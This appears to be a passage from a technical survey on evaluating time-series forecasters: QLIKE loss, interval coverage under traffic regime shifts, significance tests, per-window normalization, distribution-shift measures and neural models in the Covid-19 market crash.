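Forecasts of volatility need a different score for two reasons. Nobody observes the true variance, so researchers substitute realized variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day, which is a noisy estimate. And squared errors in variance grow enormously in a crisis. The usual choice is the quasi-likelihood loss, or QLIKE:

$$\text{QLIKE}=\frac{RV}{F}-\ln\frac{RV}{F}-1,$$

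where $RV$ is the realized variance and $F$ the forecast. The loss is zero when the two are equal. If the variance is 4, a forecast of 2 costs $2-\ln 2-1\approx 0.31$ and a forecast of 8 costs $0.5-\ln 0.5-1\approx 0.19$. Forecasting half the variance is thus worse than forecasting double, which suits risk managers, for whom underestimating risk is the costlier mistake. Squared error gives the opposite ranking, with 4 for the low forecast and 16 for the high one.

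QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the variance to its forecast. A forecast of half the variance always has a QLIKE loss of 0.31, whereas its squared error grows with the variance and is 1,024 for a forecast of 32 and a variance of 64. This makes losses from calm and turbulent days roughly comparable, which is why *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) prefers QLIKE. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) cites Patton's 2011 result that, of the commonly used losses, only squared error and QLIKE are sure to rank forecasts correctly when a noisy but unbiased estimate replaces the true variance.

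Squared error and QLIKE can still rank models differently. In Brini's comparison, the pretrained models Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.5 had lower squared errors than Log-HAR, a regression on the logarithms of recent daily, weekly and monthly volatility. But their QLIKE was higher at horizons of a week and a month because they forecast lower variances.

QLIKE also grows without limit as a forecast approaches zero, so a single bad forecast can dominate the average. To prevent this, Brini's *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) restricts each forecast to the range of volatility seen in the previous 1,000 trading days. The upper limit could lower a correct forecast at the start of a crisis with record volatility, but Brini reports that the limits rarely applied.

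### Interval coverage and the traffic study

Many forecasters give an interval as well as a single number. Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the interval, and for a 90% interval it should be 90%. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, the 90% interval is ±1.64%. If the standard deviation then rises to 4% and the interval stays the same, coverage falls to 32%.

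Overall coverage can hide poor coverage in crises. A forecaster whose intervals contain 98% of outcomes in calm months and 50% in crisis months has 90% coverage overall if calm months are five times as common. Interval width also matters, because an extremely wide interval covers everything and is useless.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, found a gap of this kind in forecasts of motorway speeds. They used five-minute readings from two public datasets, METR-LA (Los Angeles, 2012) and PEMS-BAY (San Francisco Bay Area, 2017). In each dataset, they picked the 50 sensors with the most congestion in the training data, drew three random sets of 30 from these, and forecast 50 test windows per set. Three pretrained models, Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, made zero-shot forecasts up to an hour ahead from 14 hours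 of readings.

The team labelled a forecast period as free-flowing if all its speeds were above 55 mph, as congested if all were below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise. The baseline took the current speed at a sensor and drew 100 of the speeds that had followed that speed in the training data. The table gives results for forecasts an hour ahead, with errors in mph.

| Measure | PEMS-BAY: baseline | PEMS-BAY: pretrained models | METR-LA: baseline | METR-LA: pretrained models |
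|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all periods | 3.1 | 3.0–3.1 | 12.9 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Mean absolute error, transitions | 11.1 | 11.0–11.3 | 9.5 | 9.7–10.0 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, transitions | 82% | 55–72% | 82% | 68–80% |

On the PEMS-BAY traffic data, the average error was 3 mph but the error in transitions was 11 mph. The average was low because most of the sample was free-flowing traffic. The 90% intervals covered as few as 55% of the actual speeds. In a transition, traffic tends either to keep moving at around 65 mph or to drop below 20 mph. The models produced a single range centred between 30 and 45 mph, speeds that seldom last. The baseline covered transitions better because its draws included both outcomes.

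The baseline was far less accurate overall than the pretrained models on METR-LA, but about as accurate on PEMS-BAY. In transitions, when drivers most need a forecast, its average error was about the same as theirs on both datasets, so the pretrained models' large advantage on METR-LA disappeared. Wang and colleagues also replaced some of each model's sampled forecasts with draws from the baseline. This raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in PEMS-BAY transitions from 55% to 71%, but the method made intervals roughly 50 to 80% wider.

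The study sorted periods by the speeds that occurred, which can make even a correct forecast look bad (the forecaster's dilemma). If traffic at 60 mph has a 5% chance of slowing down, a correct 90% interval can exclude every slowdown and so have zero coverage among them. Some of the low coverage therefore comes from the sorting, and even the baseline reached only 82%. The 27-percentage-point gap between the baseline and Chronos-Bolt on the same periods is better evidence, although sorting by outcome also favours wide intervals. Sorting by the speed at the time of the forecast would avoid the problem.

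### Why profits are a poor measure of accuracy

Financial studies often report the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. This ratio can improve while forecasts become less accurate. Suppose a share returns 0.5%. A forecast of −0.1% is off by 0.6 percentage points and a forecast of 3% is off by 2.5, but a trader who buys only when the forecast is positive makes money only with the 3% forecast. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) explains that such mismatches arise because error measures ignore the rule that turns forecasts into trades and the cost of trading.

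Wade (2026), in *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?*, forecast the weekly volatility of 465 US shares in 2024 and 2025. The model with the lowest squared error (0.0298) produced a minimum-variance portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, while a model with an error of 0.0315 produced one with a ratio of 0.98. With only two years of returns, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.7, so this difference may well be luck. In electricity trading, *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found several cases where a notable fall in forecast error came with lower profits and a lower Sharpe ratio.

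In an example from Brini that doesn't depend on luck, a perfect forecast is worth less to an investor than Log-HAR's forecast after trading costs. The investor adjusts a holding every day to keep its volatility constant. Before costs, a perfect forecast of the next day's variance is worth 4% of wealth a year, and Log-HAR's is worth 3.5%. After costs, the perfect forecast is worth 1.6% and Log-HAR's 2.6%. The perfect forecast changes so much from day to day that following it means trading about 73 times the investor's wealth each year, against about 29 times for Log-HAR.

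### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasters using the difference between their losses on each date. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is adjusted because nearby dates tend to have similar differences. If the forecasters are equally accurate, the statistic falls between about −2 and 2 in 95% of samples. The test can show that one forecaster was better on average over the whole period, but not when it was better.

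*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats the daily or quarterly differences in forecast loss as returns on switching from a baseline to a model. If these differences are uncorrelated over time, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is their Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of dates. Two models can have the same average gain but very different worst periods. For US economic growth one quarter ahead, neural networks reduced the average squared error more than professional forecasters did, but when the professionals did worse than the baseline, it was by a much smaller margin.

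When many models are compared, some will look good by luck. The Model Confidence Set procedure starts with all of them, removes the worst if it is significantly worse than the others, and repeats until the remaining models don't differ significantly. The final set should contain the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Noisy data leave more models in the set, so a model can stay in without being good. In Brini's one-day forecasts, a regression with an extra term for price jumps had an average QLIKE loss 18% higher than Log-HAR's, yet it stayed in the set for 92% of assets.

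*Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) proposes a test that can detect whether one forecaster was better for part of the period. This fluctuation test computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic in a window that moves through the sample, and takes the largest absolute value. The threshold is higher than for a single Diebold–Mariano test, at about 3 for a window of 30% of the sample, because checking many windows makes a large value more likely to occur by chance. In a survey of forecasting under instability, Rossi recommends such local measures over averages, and adds that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its relative accuracy to change.

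Both the global and the moving test can fail when a crash is short. For Brini's shares, a 30% window spans about two years, while the worst of the Covid crash lasted weeks. In *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) show that one very large difference can even hide a previously obvious advantage. They compared professional estimates of US economic growth with a naive estimate of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' root mean squared error was 0.22 times the naive one, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27. Adding three quarters of 2020 improved the ratio to 0.16, but the statistic shrank to −1.92 and was no longer significant.

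Suppose the difference is $D$ on one date out of $T$ and close to zero on all others. The average is then $D/T$. The standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{T}$, so the standard error of the average is also about $D/T$. The statistic, which is their ratio, is therefore close to 1 however large $D$ becomes.

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving a short crisis out of the pooled test and examining it separately. If the crisis date is known, one can check whether the difference in forecast accuracy is extreme then compared with other times. In simulations with 80 dates, they made one forecaster's inputs much noisier on the last date only. This check detected the change in 67% of runs, the Diebold–Mariano test in 3% and the fluctuation test in 2%.

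A model's advantage can be statistically significant in calm periods and insignificant in a crisis without having shrunk, because the crisis sample is smaller and noisier. Concluding from separate tests that it shrank is another common mistake. Showing that the advantage shrank requires testing the difference between the two advantages directly.

### Many days, few crises

A study of 50 assets over 33 days of the Covid crash has 1,650 daily results, but they all come from one event. Shares also move together much more in a crash. In Wade's data, the average correlation between two shares, ignoring its sign, was 0.15 in a quiet week of January 2018 and 0.55 in the week of 23 March 2020. If forecast errors had a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of $N$ shares, their average would be as uncertain as that of

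$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent shares. With 465 shares and a correlation of 0.55, that is fewer than two.

Consecutive days are not independent, so Chagas and colleagues resample the test data in blocks of ten days, which keeps neighbouring days together. They report a regime only if it has at least 30 observations. Resampling in blocks gives a more realistic margin of error for the crises in the data, but it can't show how much the next crisis might differ, because every block comes from the same few events.

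The small number of separate crises limits how strong the evidence can be. If a model and a baseline are equally good, the model has a one-in-four chance of winning in both 2008 and 2020. Its chance of winning in five crises out of five is about 3%. Researchers can add events by using older data or countries with their own crises, such as Sri Lanka's default, but crises differ from one another. *Heads, Not Backbones* compares a network that forecasts a mixture of several normal distributions with one that forecasts a single normal distribution. At the longest horizon, the mixture improved the skill score by 13.9 percentage points in the 1970s and by 1.8 in the 2008 crisis. At the shortest, it raised the score by 4.4 points in the 1970s but lowered it by 5.3 in 2008.

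## What does rescaling each input window fix, and what does it miss?

Many current neural forecasters use per-window normalization to keep an old mean from biasing their forecasts. This method subtracts each context window's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the network receives it, then reverses both steps on the forecast. The network therefore compares each day with the recent average, whereas the bakery's fitted rule kept comparing each day with the old average of 100 loaves.

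### The method and its variants

For a context window $x=(x_1,\dots,x_L)$, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the window's mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$.
2. Subtract $m(x)$ from every value and divide by $s(x)$.
3. Pass the rescaled window to the network $g$, which returns a forecast in rescaled units.
4. Multiply that forecast by $s(x)$ and add $m(x)$.

With $z$ for the rescaled window, the whole forecaster is

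$$f(x)=m(x)+s(x)\,g(z),\qquad z=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}.$$

The older alternative, global normalization, uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set, which become outdated when the series' distribution shifts.

*Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which most papers call RevIN. The original version also uses two learned numbers to stretch and shift the rescaled window, then reverses this on the output. Berthelier and colleagues found these numbers unnecessary when they trained PatchTST with and without them, as the average improvement over no normalization was 70.6% either way. Measuring the training error in rescaled units helped slightly more, perhaps because it stops large-scale windows from counting more than small-scale ones.

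Several variants try to restore or predict what the rescaling removes. *Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) addresses "over-stationarization", where rescaling makes different series look alike, by feeding the removed statistics back into the attention layers. In 2023, Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *Dish-TS*, replaced the fixed formulas for the mean and standard deviation with two small networks. One estimates the level and scale of the context window, and the other predicts the level and scale of the values to come:

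$$\hat y = s_{\text{out}}\;g\!\left(\frac{x-m_{\text{in}}}{s_{\text{in}}}\right)+m_{\text{out}}.$$

During training, the second network also receives the true mean of the target as guidance. Adding Dish-TS to then-current forecasting models reduced their errors by more than 20% on average. But in March 2026, Berthelier and colleagues still saw no efficient, lightweight successor to RevIN.

### Why a change of level does no harm

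Suppose a window $x$ becomes $x'=ax+b$, with $a>0$, and let $z'$ be the rescaled version of $x'$. Three lines show what happens to the forecast:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m(x')&=b+a\,m(x), \qquad s(x')=a\,s(x),\\
z'&=\frac{x'-m(x')}{s(x')}=\frac{a\,[x-m(x)]}{a\,s(x)}=z,\\
f(x')&=m(x')+s(x')\,g(z')=b+a\,[m(x)+s(x)\,g(z)]=b+a f(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

This property, $f(ax+b)=a f(x)+b$, is known as affine equivariance. It holds for any network $g$, trained or not, because $g$ receives the same rescaled window $z$ in both cases. As an example, take a network that returns 1.5 for the rescaled window (−1, 0, 1):

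| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Forecast | Actual value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| 68, 70, 72 | 70 | 2 | 73 | 74 | 1 |
| 16, 20, 24 | 20 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 2 |

Adding 60 to the whole series leaves the error unchanged. Doubling the series doubles the error, so the error stays the same share of the values.

*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) confirmed the property in two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) also compresses extreme values after rescaling, but that step acts on $z$, so the proof still applies. When Bishi and colleagues doubled a real window, Chronos-2's forecast doubled exactly. When they added 1,000 to the series, its error changed by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding in the model's arithmetic.

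This protection slightly increases error in stable conditions. Suppose the bakery's rule uses the mean of the last 30 days instead of the fixed 100. Before the jump to 160 loaves, its expected squared error is just under 150, compared with 144 for the original rule, because a 30-day mean is a noisy estimate of the true average. After the jump, once the window has filled with new data, its error is again just under 150, compared with 720 for the original rule.

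### Changes that rescaling leaves in place

The proof covers changes that move the past and the future together. Suppose the bakery's ovens can make at most 170 loaves a day. Sales of 80, 90 and 100 might lead to 110 the next day, but sales of 150, 160 and 170 cannot lead to more than 170. Both windows become (−1, 0, 1) after rescaling. A network that forecasts 110 for the first must forecast 180 for the second, because rescaling has removed the difference in level between them. Berthelier and colleagues use a similar example of a signal with a ceiling.

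Rescaling also doesn't correct for a change in how values depend on earlier ones. When the bakery's customers start to buy for two days at a time, the mean and standard deviation of sales stay the same, so rescaling leaves the old rule's squared error at about 468. Rescaling doesn't correct for changes in timing or shape either. If a daily peak moves from 8 a.m. to noon, it is still at noon after rescaling. *Frequency Adaptive Normalization for Non-Stationary Time Series Forecasting*, from 2024, criticizes RevIN for failing to handle changing seasonal patterns, and normalizes the window's main cycles as well.

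A jump inside the context window leaves the window's mean between the old and new levels. Six days after the bakery's jump, a 30-day window holds 24 days near 100 and six near 160, and its mean is 112. The rule then forecasts about 141 loaves after a day of 160. A neural network might do better, because the rescaled window still contains the jump. Choi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of three pretrained models, and it could detect a strong change in mean, a strong change in variance or a strong trend in a window. Chronos-2's representations remained the most informative as the changes got weaker. The experiment did not test whether the models' forecasts use this information well.

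A jump after the window ends is even harder to handle, because the algorithm's last step adds back a mean that is already out of date. RevIN's designers assumed that the target's mean and standard deviation differ from the window's in a fixed way. Berthelier and colleagues found that in real data the difference varies over time and between series. Their learned corrections for a fixed difference cut the error by 15% on synthetic data built to have one, but did not work on real data. Dish-TS predicts the difference for each window, but it can anticipate a change only if recent values contain some sign of it. It also no longer guarantees equivariance, because adding 60 to every value may not raise a learned estimate of the mean by exactly 60.

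### When rescaling makes forecasts worse

Berthelier and colleagues compared the options on customers and sensors not in the training data. The table shows PatchTST's mean squared error for 24-hour forecasts made from a week of hourly data.

| Dataset | No normalization | Global | Per-window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 |
| Road traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 |

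The gain for electricity is very large because customers use very different amounts. The traffic sensors resemble one another and change little over time, so rescaling had little to correct, and it removed useful information about each series' level.

Fu and Yang (*Noise or Signal?*, 2025) got the opposite result on an electricity dataset. When they added RevIN to DLinear, its squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead rose from 13.3 to 104.0. The mean absolute error only about doubled, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a small number of very large errors must account for most of the increase. Fu and Yang attribute this to outliers, which distort a window's mean and standard deviation. A version based on medians had a squared error of 12.9.

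The two studies may disagree because they cleaned their data differently. Berthelier and colleagues removed windows with no variation, because dividing by a standard deviation near zero produces enormous numbers. Fu and Yang's data probably contained many nearly flat windows. They report that the standard deviation was on average more than 500 million times the median distance from the median, which is possible only if at least half the values in some windows were almost identical.

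Medians are not always the safer choice, because a spike in the window may be a data error or the first sign of a more volatile regime, and medians play down the spike in either case. On exchange rates 720 steps ahead, the squared error was 0.84 with RevIN and 0.80 with the median version, against 0.35 for DLinear without rescaling. Fu and Yang also tried choosing the method for each dataset based on how frequent its recent breaks were, but this did worse than always using medians.

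### Measuring the size of a shift

An operator with a deployed forecaster may want to know which changes in the data are large enough to worry about. A common measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two samples of equal size, sort each from lowest to highest and average the gaps between values of the same rank. If three weekday readings are 100, 200 and 300 vehicles and three weekend readings are 90, 150 and 240, the distance is $(10+50+60)/3=40$ vehicles. The general formula compares the two distributions' quantiles:

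$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ and $G^{-1}(u)$ are the values below which a share $u$ of each distribution lies.

Adding $b$ to every reading gives a distance of $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large, but it doesn't change the error of a forecaster with per-window normalization. The distance also misses changes in timing, because sorting discards the order of the readings. If the morning peak moves to noon and the day's values are otherwise the same, the distance is zero, but a forecaster that expects the old peak will fail.

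### The stress test on weekends, quiet hours and new places

Bishi and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls more when distances are larger. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 zero-shot on two sets of speed data, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, and on LargeST-SD, a year of traffic counts from 716 sensors in San Diego. The models used a context window of 512 readings to forecast the next 12, which cover one hour in the speed data and three hours in the San Diego data.

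Each dataset provided three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a group in a different location. For each shift, the table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in mean absolute error. The distances are in mph for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

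| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | New location | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | New location | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
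| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | New location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Of the San Diego shifts, weekends had the lowest distance but were the only one that raised the error. The off-peak shifts had the highest distances, and both models became more accurate under all of them. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, which could easily be chance ($p=0.20$). Two other measures, the difference in means and the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, did no better.

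The negative correlation mostly reflects how hard each period is to forecast. Off-peak traffic was easier for every model in the study, including those without per-window normalization. When Bishi and colleagues instead measured the loss of skill relative to a historical average, the correlation was 0.02, though nine shifts are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. The new location in METR-LA no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average lost even more accuracy there. San Diego weekends still had the largest loss of skill.

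Equivariance can make a large distance harmless, but that is probably not the only reason the measure failed. If it were, rescaling the windows before computing the distance should have helped, but the correlation was still −0.56 across the 18 combinations of model and shift. The distance also ignores the order of the readings, and rescaling does not change that.

The weekend failure changed which model was best. On San Diego weekends, a historical average had an error of 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2, although both pretrained models were more accurate on weekdays. The evidence that error increased is stronger for Chronos-2. When the team resampled whole days, the 95% interval for the increase was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM.

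Nearly all the increase in error came on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays and TimesFM's was 34% higher. On Sundays, Chronos-2's error was 2% higher and TimesFM's was 10% lower. The length of the context window probably explains this. In San Diego, 512 readings cover five days and eight hours, so from 8 a.m. on a Saturday the window contains five weekdays and no earlier weekend, while by Sunday it includes Saturday.

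### Attempts to repair the weekend failure

Shortening the context window did not fix the weekend errors. With 48 hours of readings they changed by about 3%, and with 24 hours they rose to 29.76 for Chronos-2 and 33.15 for TimesFM. If the likely explanation is right, a longer window that reaches back to the previous Saturday would be a better test. Another option is to supply the day of the week. Chronos-2 accepts inputs whose future values are known, but in this study it received only past traffic.

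The clearest result came from retraining Graph WaveNet, a smaller network that learns from the traffic data itself and shares information between sensors. Bishi and colleagues trained it on different selections of days and tested each version on weekends.

| Training data | Weekend error |
|---|---|
| All weekdays | 24.67 |
| Weekdays only, cut to the size of the weekend data | 29.27 |
| Weekends only | 15.60 |
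| Random sample of all days, same size as the weekend data | 15.35 |

The last three versions had the same amount of training data, so the difference between errors of about 15 and 29 comes from whether that data included weekends. Adding the remaining weekdays lowered the weekday-only version's error by less than five vehicles. Mixing weekdays into the weekend data did no harm, because the difference between 15.35 and 15.60 is about as large as the variation between training runs.

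Per-window normalization did not make up for the lack of weekends in the training data. The Graph WaveNet trained only on weekdays had a weekend error of 27.85 with per-window normalization, up from 24.67 with global normalization. Its weekend error was 26% higher than its weekday error, down from 43%, but that gap must have narrowed because its weekday error rose by a larger proportion.

The team also tried test-time adaptation, which updates some of a deployed model's parameters on incoming data. They added an adapter, a small set of adjustable weights, to Chronos-2. The adapter was first trained on weekdays, then updated with one training step on each context window, without using future values. Before training it, the team publicly predicted that it would remove at least a tenth of the weekend damage. The adapter reduced the pinball loss, a score for quantile forecasts, by 13.1% on weekday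 validation data, but on weekends it raised that loss by 8.3% and the mean absolute error from 26.14 to 27.80.

The successful repair did not change either pretrained model. A router used the timestamp to choose whichever model had been most accurate on validation data for that kind of day, which meant Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. Over the whole test period its error was 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 and 22.20 for TimesFM, though Graph WaveNet trained on all days did better, at 18.50. The router needs past data from both regimes and a calendar that shows when each regime change will happen, but no calendar shows when a market will crash.

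### Why distance predicts loss in another study

In *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) used 30 datasets from fields such as electricity, weather and web traffic, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained two forecasters, PatchTST and Lag-Llama, on one dataset at a time and tested them on all 30. Forecast loss had a correlation above 0.60 with the distance between the training and test datasets for two training datasets, one of traffic and one of electricity use, but the correlation was negative for a dataset of Uber trips.

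Their distance also contains more information than the one in the traffic study. They drew 20,000 windows of 48 values from each dataset and summarized them by a vector of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the values at different positions in the window vary together. The distance between datasets 1 and 2 is then

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

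When the bakery's customers start to buy for two days at a time, single-day sales keep the same distribution, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is zero. But the covariance between one day and the next changes from 135 to −135, and for two-day windows the formula gives a distance of $\sqrt{180}\approx 13.4$ loaves. A distance based on whole windows can therefore detect a change in dependence that a distance based on single readings misses. *TSDS-Toolbox* (2026) collects other distance measures, including dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses series in time to align them before comparison.

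The two studies also differ in that one compares separate datasets, while the other compares weekdays and weekends on the same roads. Bishi and colleagues note that separate datasets differ much more in level and scale. Level and scale can't be the full explanation, because PatchTST normally rescales each window too. Web traffic and electricity use also differ in their cycles and dependence, and a model trained on one hasn't learned the other's patterns.

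Chen and colleagues' correlation between distance and loss may arise partly because datasets far from the traffic and electricity data are harder to forecast. They compared distance with the loss itself, not with the increase in loss over a model trained on the right data. The correlation also remained strong after they trained each model further on the dataset used for testing, when distance from the original training data should matter less.

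## How did neural forecasters fare in the Covid-19 crash?

The S&P 500 closed at a record 3,386 on 19 February 2020 and at 2,237 on 23 March, a fall of 34% in 23 trading days. On 16 March it lost 12%, and the VIX closed at 82.7, above its highest close in the 2008 crisis. The S&P 500 passed its February record on 18 August, less than five months after the low. After the 2007–09 crash, it took four years to rise from its low to a new record.

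Share prices first fell sharply around the world on 24 February, as infections spread. *Comparison of the accuracy of forecasts based on neural networks* (Morkowski, 2022) cites an estimate that listed companies lost $9 trillion in value in the first nine days of March. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to nearly zero on 15 March and promised on 23 March to buy unlimited amounts of bonds. Congress approved about $2 trillion of relief four days later.

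Forecasters that relied on past prices had almost no warning. On 21 February, recent US share prices still looked calm, and no earlier price data covered a worldwide lockdown. The fast policy response also made 2008 a poor guide to the crash. Measured by Kim and colleagues' threshold for implied volatility, the volatile period lasted more than seven months in 2008–09 and less than seven weeks in 2020. A model that had learned from 2008 how long high volatility lasts would probably have been forecasting too much volatility by May.

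The difficulty of the test also depended on what a model was forecasting. Share prices are close to a random walk even in calm markets, so models that forecast them had little skill to lose. Volatility is persistent, so a model could forecast another turbulent day after several turbulent ones without any information about why prices were falling.

### Prices and exchange rates

In *Stock Price Forecasting in Presence of Covid-19 Pandemic*, Mottaghi and Farhangdoost (2021) forecast the next day's share price for six large US companies. They trained an LSTM, XGBoost (a collection of decision trees) and an autoregression (a linear regression on recent prices) on daily data from January 2015 to December 2019. They tested the models on data from January 2020 to April 2021, with the last-value forecast as a baseline.

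The autoregression's mean absolute error was within 1.5% of the baseline's for every company, and both machine-learning models did worse. The table shows their errors as multiples of the last-value forecast's error, along with how much each company's average price rose between the training and test periods.

| Company | Average price, test ÷ training | LSTM error ÷ last-value error | XGBoost error ÷ last-value error |
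|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 7.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Apple | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Google | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Facebook | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The LSTM did worst where prices had risen most. Tesla's share price never closed above $94 in the training data but reached $833 in the test. The LSTM's errors therefore probably came more from input windows unlike any in training than from the crash. The fall took up only 23 of the 316 test days, and these companies' shares rose strongly for most of the rest.

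The XGBoost result is harder to explain. Decision trees can't forecast much above the highest value in their training data, so a model fitted to Tesla's prices up to 2019 should have missed by about $295 on average, but the reported error is $19. Mottaghi and Farhangdoost must have refitted XGBoost during the test or trained it on something other than raw prices, but they report neither. If they treated the LSTM differently, the comparison between the two models is unfair.

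The study also has no test from before 2020, so it can't show that the LSTM lost skill in the pandemic. The LSTM might have been less accurate than the last-value forecast in 2019 too, as the neural network was on Hewamalage and colleagues' simulated random walks, where the process generating the data didn't change.

Morkowski compared periods before and after the outbreak, forecasting the euro's exchange rates with the US dollar, the Swiss franc and the pound from one to ten days ahead. The models were an LSTM, a plain feedforward network and an extreme learning machine, whose hidden layer keeps its random starting parameters. Morkowski ran each type in 49 configurations and refitted them every day on the previous 100 days of data.

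The score was the share of forecasts that got the direction of the change right. Unlike an average error, it doesn't automatically get worse when prices move more. Between the last quarter of 2019 and the first quarter of 2020, the score fell in 68 of 90 combinations of network, currency and horizon. This drop looks like much weaker evidence of a pandemic effect when compared with the longer record. The table gives the score for five-day forecasts, averaged over all the networks.

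| Currency | Average of the ten quarters before 2020 | Lowest of those quarters | Last quarter of 2019 | First quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 55% | 42% | 64% | 53% |
| Swiss franc | 52% | 39% | 62% | 39% |
| Pound | 52% | 35% | 50% | 47% |

The dollar forecasts seem to have got much worse mainly because they were unusually accurate in the last quarter of 2019. Only the franc's score fell below its earlier range, by less than one percentage point. A quarter contains only about 13 separate five-day periods, so even a score of 39% could easily be bad luck. Morkowski compared ten quarters before the outbreak with ten after it and found that accuracy had risen for some networks and currencies and fallen for others.

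The study has no naive baseline, such as a forecast that the latest movement will continue. Daily refitting may have helped the networks recover, because by late July 2020 their training data came entirely from after the crash began. The study did not include networks that stayed fixed, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### Volatility and a common baseline

*Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2026) provides better evidence on whether networks lost skill, because it scores networks and a simple regression on the same days in several periods. Both forecast the realized volatility of the S&P 500. The regression, HAR, uses the latest day's volatility and the averages over the last week and month. The study doesn't include a last-value forecast, but HAR is the standard baseline for this task and is usually harder to beat.

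Kilic refitted every model once a year on the previous ten years of data. In March 2020, the models therefore had parameters fitted to data from 2010 to 2019, although their inputs included each new day's volatility. The table shows mean squared errors for one-day-ahead forecasts.

| Model | Dec 2007–June 2009 | Jan 2010–June 2013 | Feb–Apr 2020 | June 2021–Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.315 | 0.066 | 0.865 | 0.059 |
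| Feedforward network | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.846 | 0.055 |
| GRU with attention | 0.440 | 0.065 | 1.237 | 0.053 |
| LSTM | 0.440 | 0.067 | 1.475 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | 0.479 | 0.068 | 1.632 | 0.060 |

HAR's error was 13 times as high in early 2020 as in 2010–13, and the LSTM's was 22 times as high. If the LSTM's error had also been 13 times as high, it would have been about 0.88. By that estimate, a little over half of the LSTM's increase came from days that were harder for both models, and the rest came from the LSTM getting worse relative to HAR. The split is rough because HAR probably lost some skill too.

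The models rank in the same order for early 2020 under QLIKE, so a few very large squared errors can't explain the result. The three-month sample has only 62 trading days and one crash, but the LSTM's error was also 40% above HAR's in 2007–09. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than HAR from mid-2021, by which time its training data included 2020.

In early 2020, the feedforward network, which has a single hidden layer, matched HAR on forecasts one day ahead. That result fits the idea that simpler networks are safer in a crisis, but the results at 22 trading days do not. At that horizon, the network's squared error was 4.74, compared with 3.85 for the LSTM and 3.37 for HAR.

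The ten-year training window left out the 2008 crisis, much as Kim and colleagues did on purpose in their option-volatility experiment. Kilic also trained the models on all data since 1996, including 2008, and reports qualitatively similar results for the same episodes, so missing 2008 is unlikely to be the main reason the recurrent networks fell behind. Refitting every quarter instead of every year also didn't change the broad ranking over the full sample.

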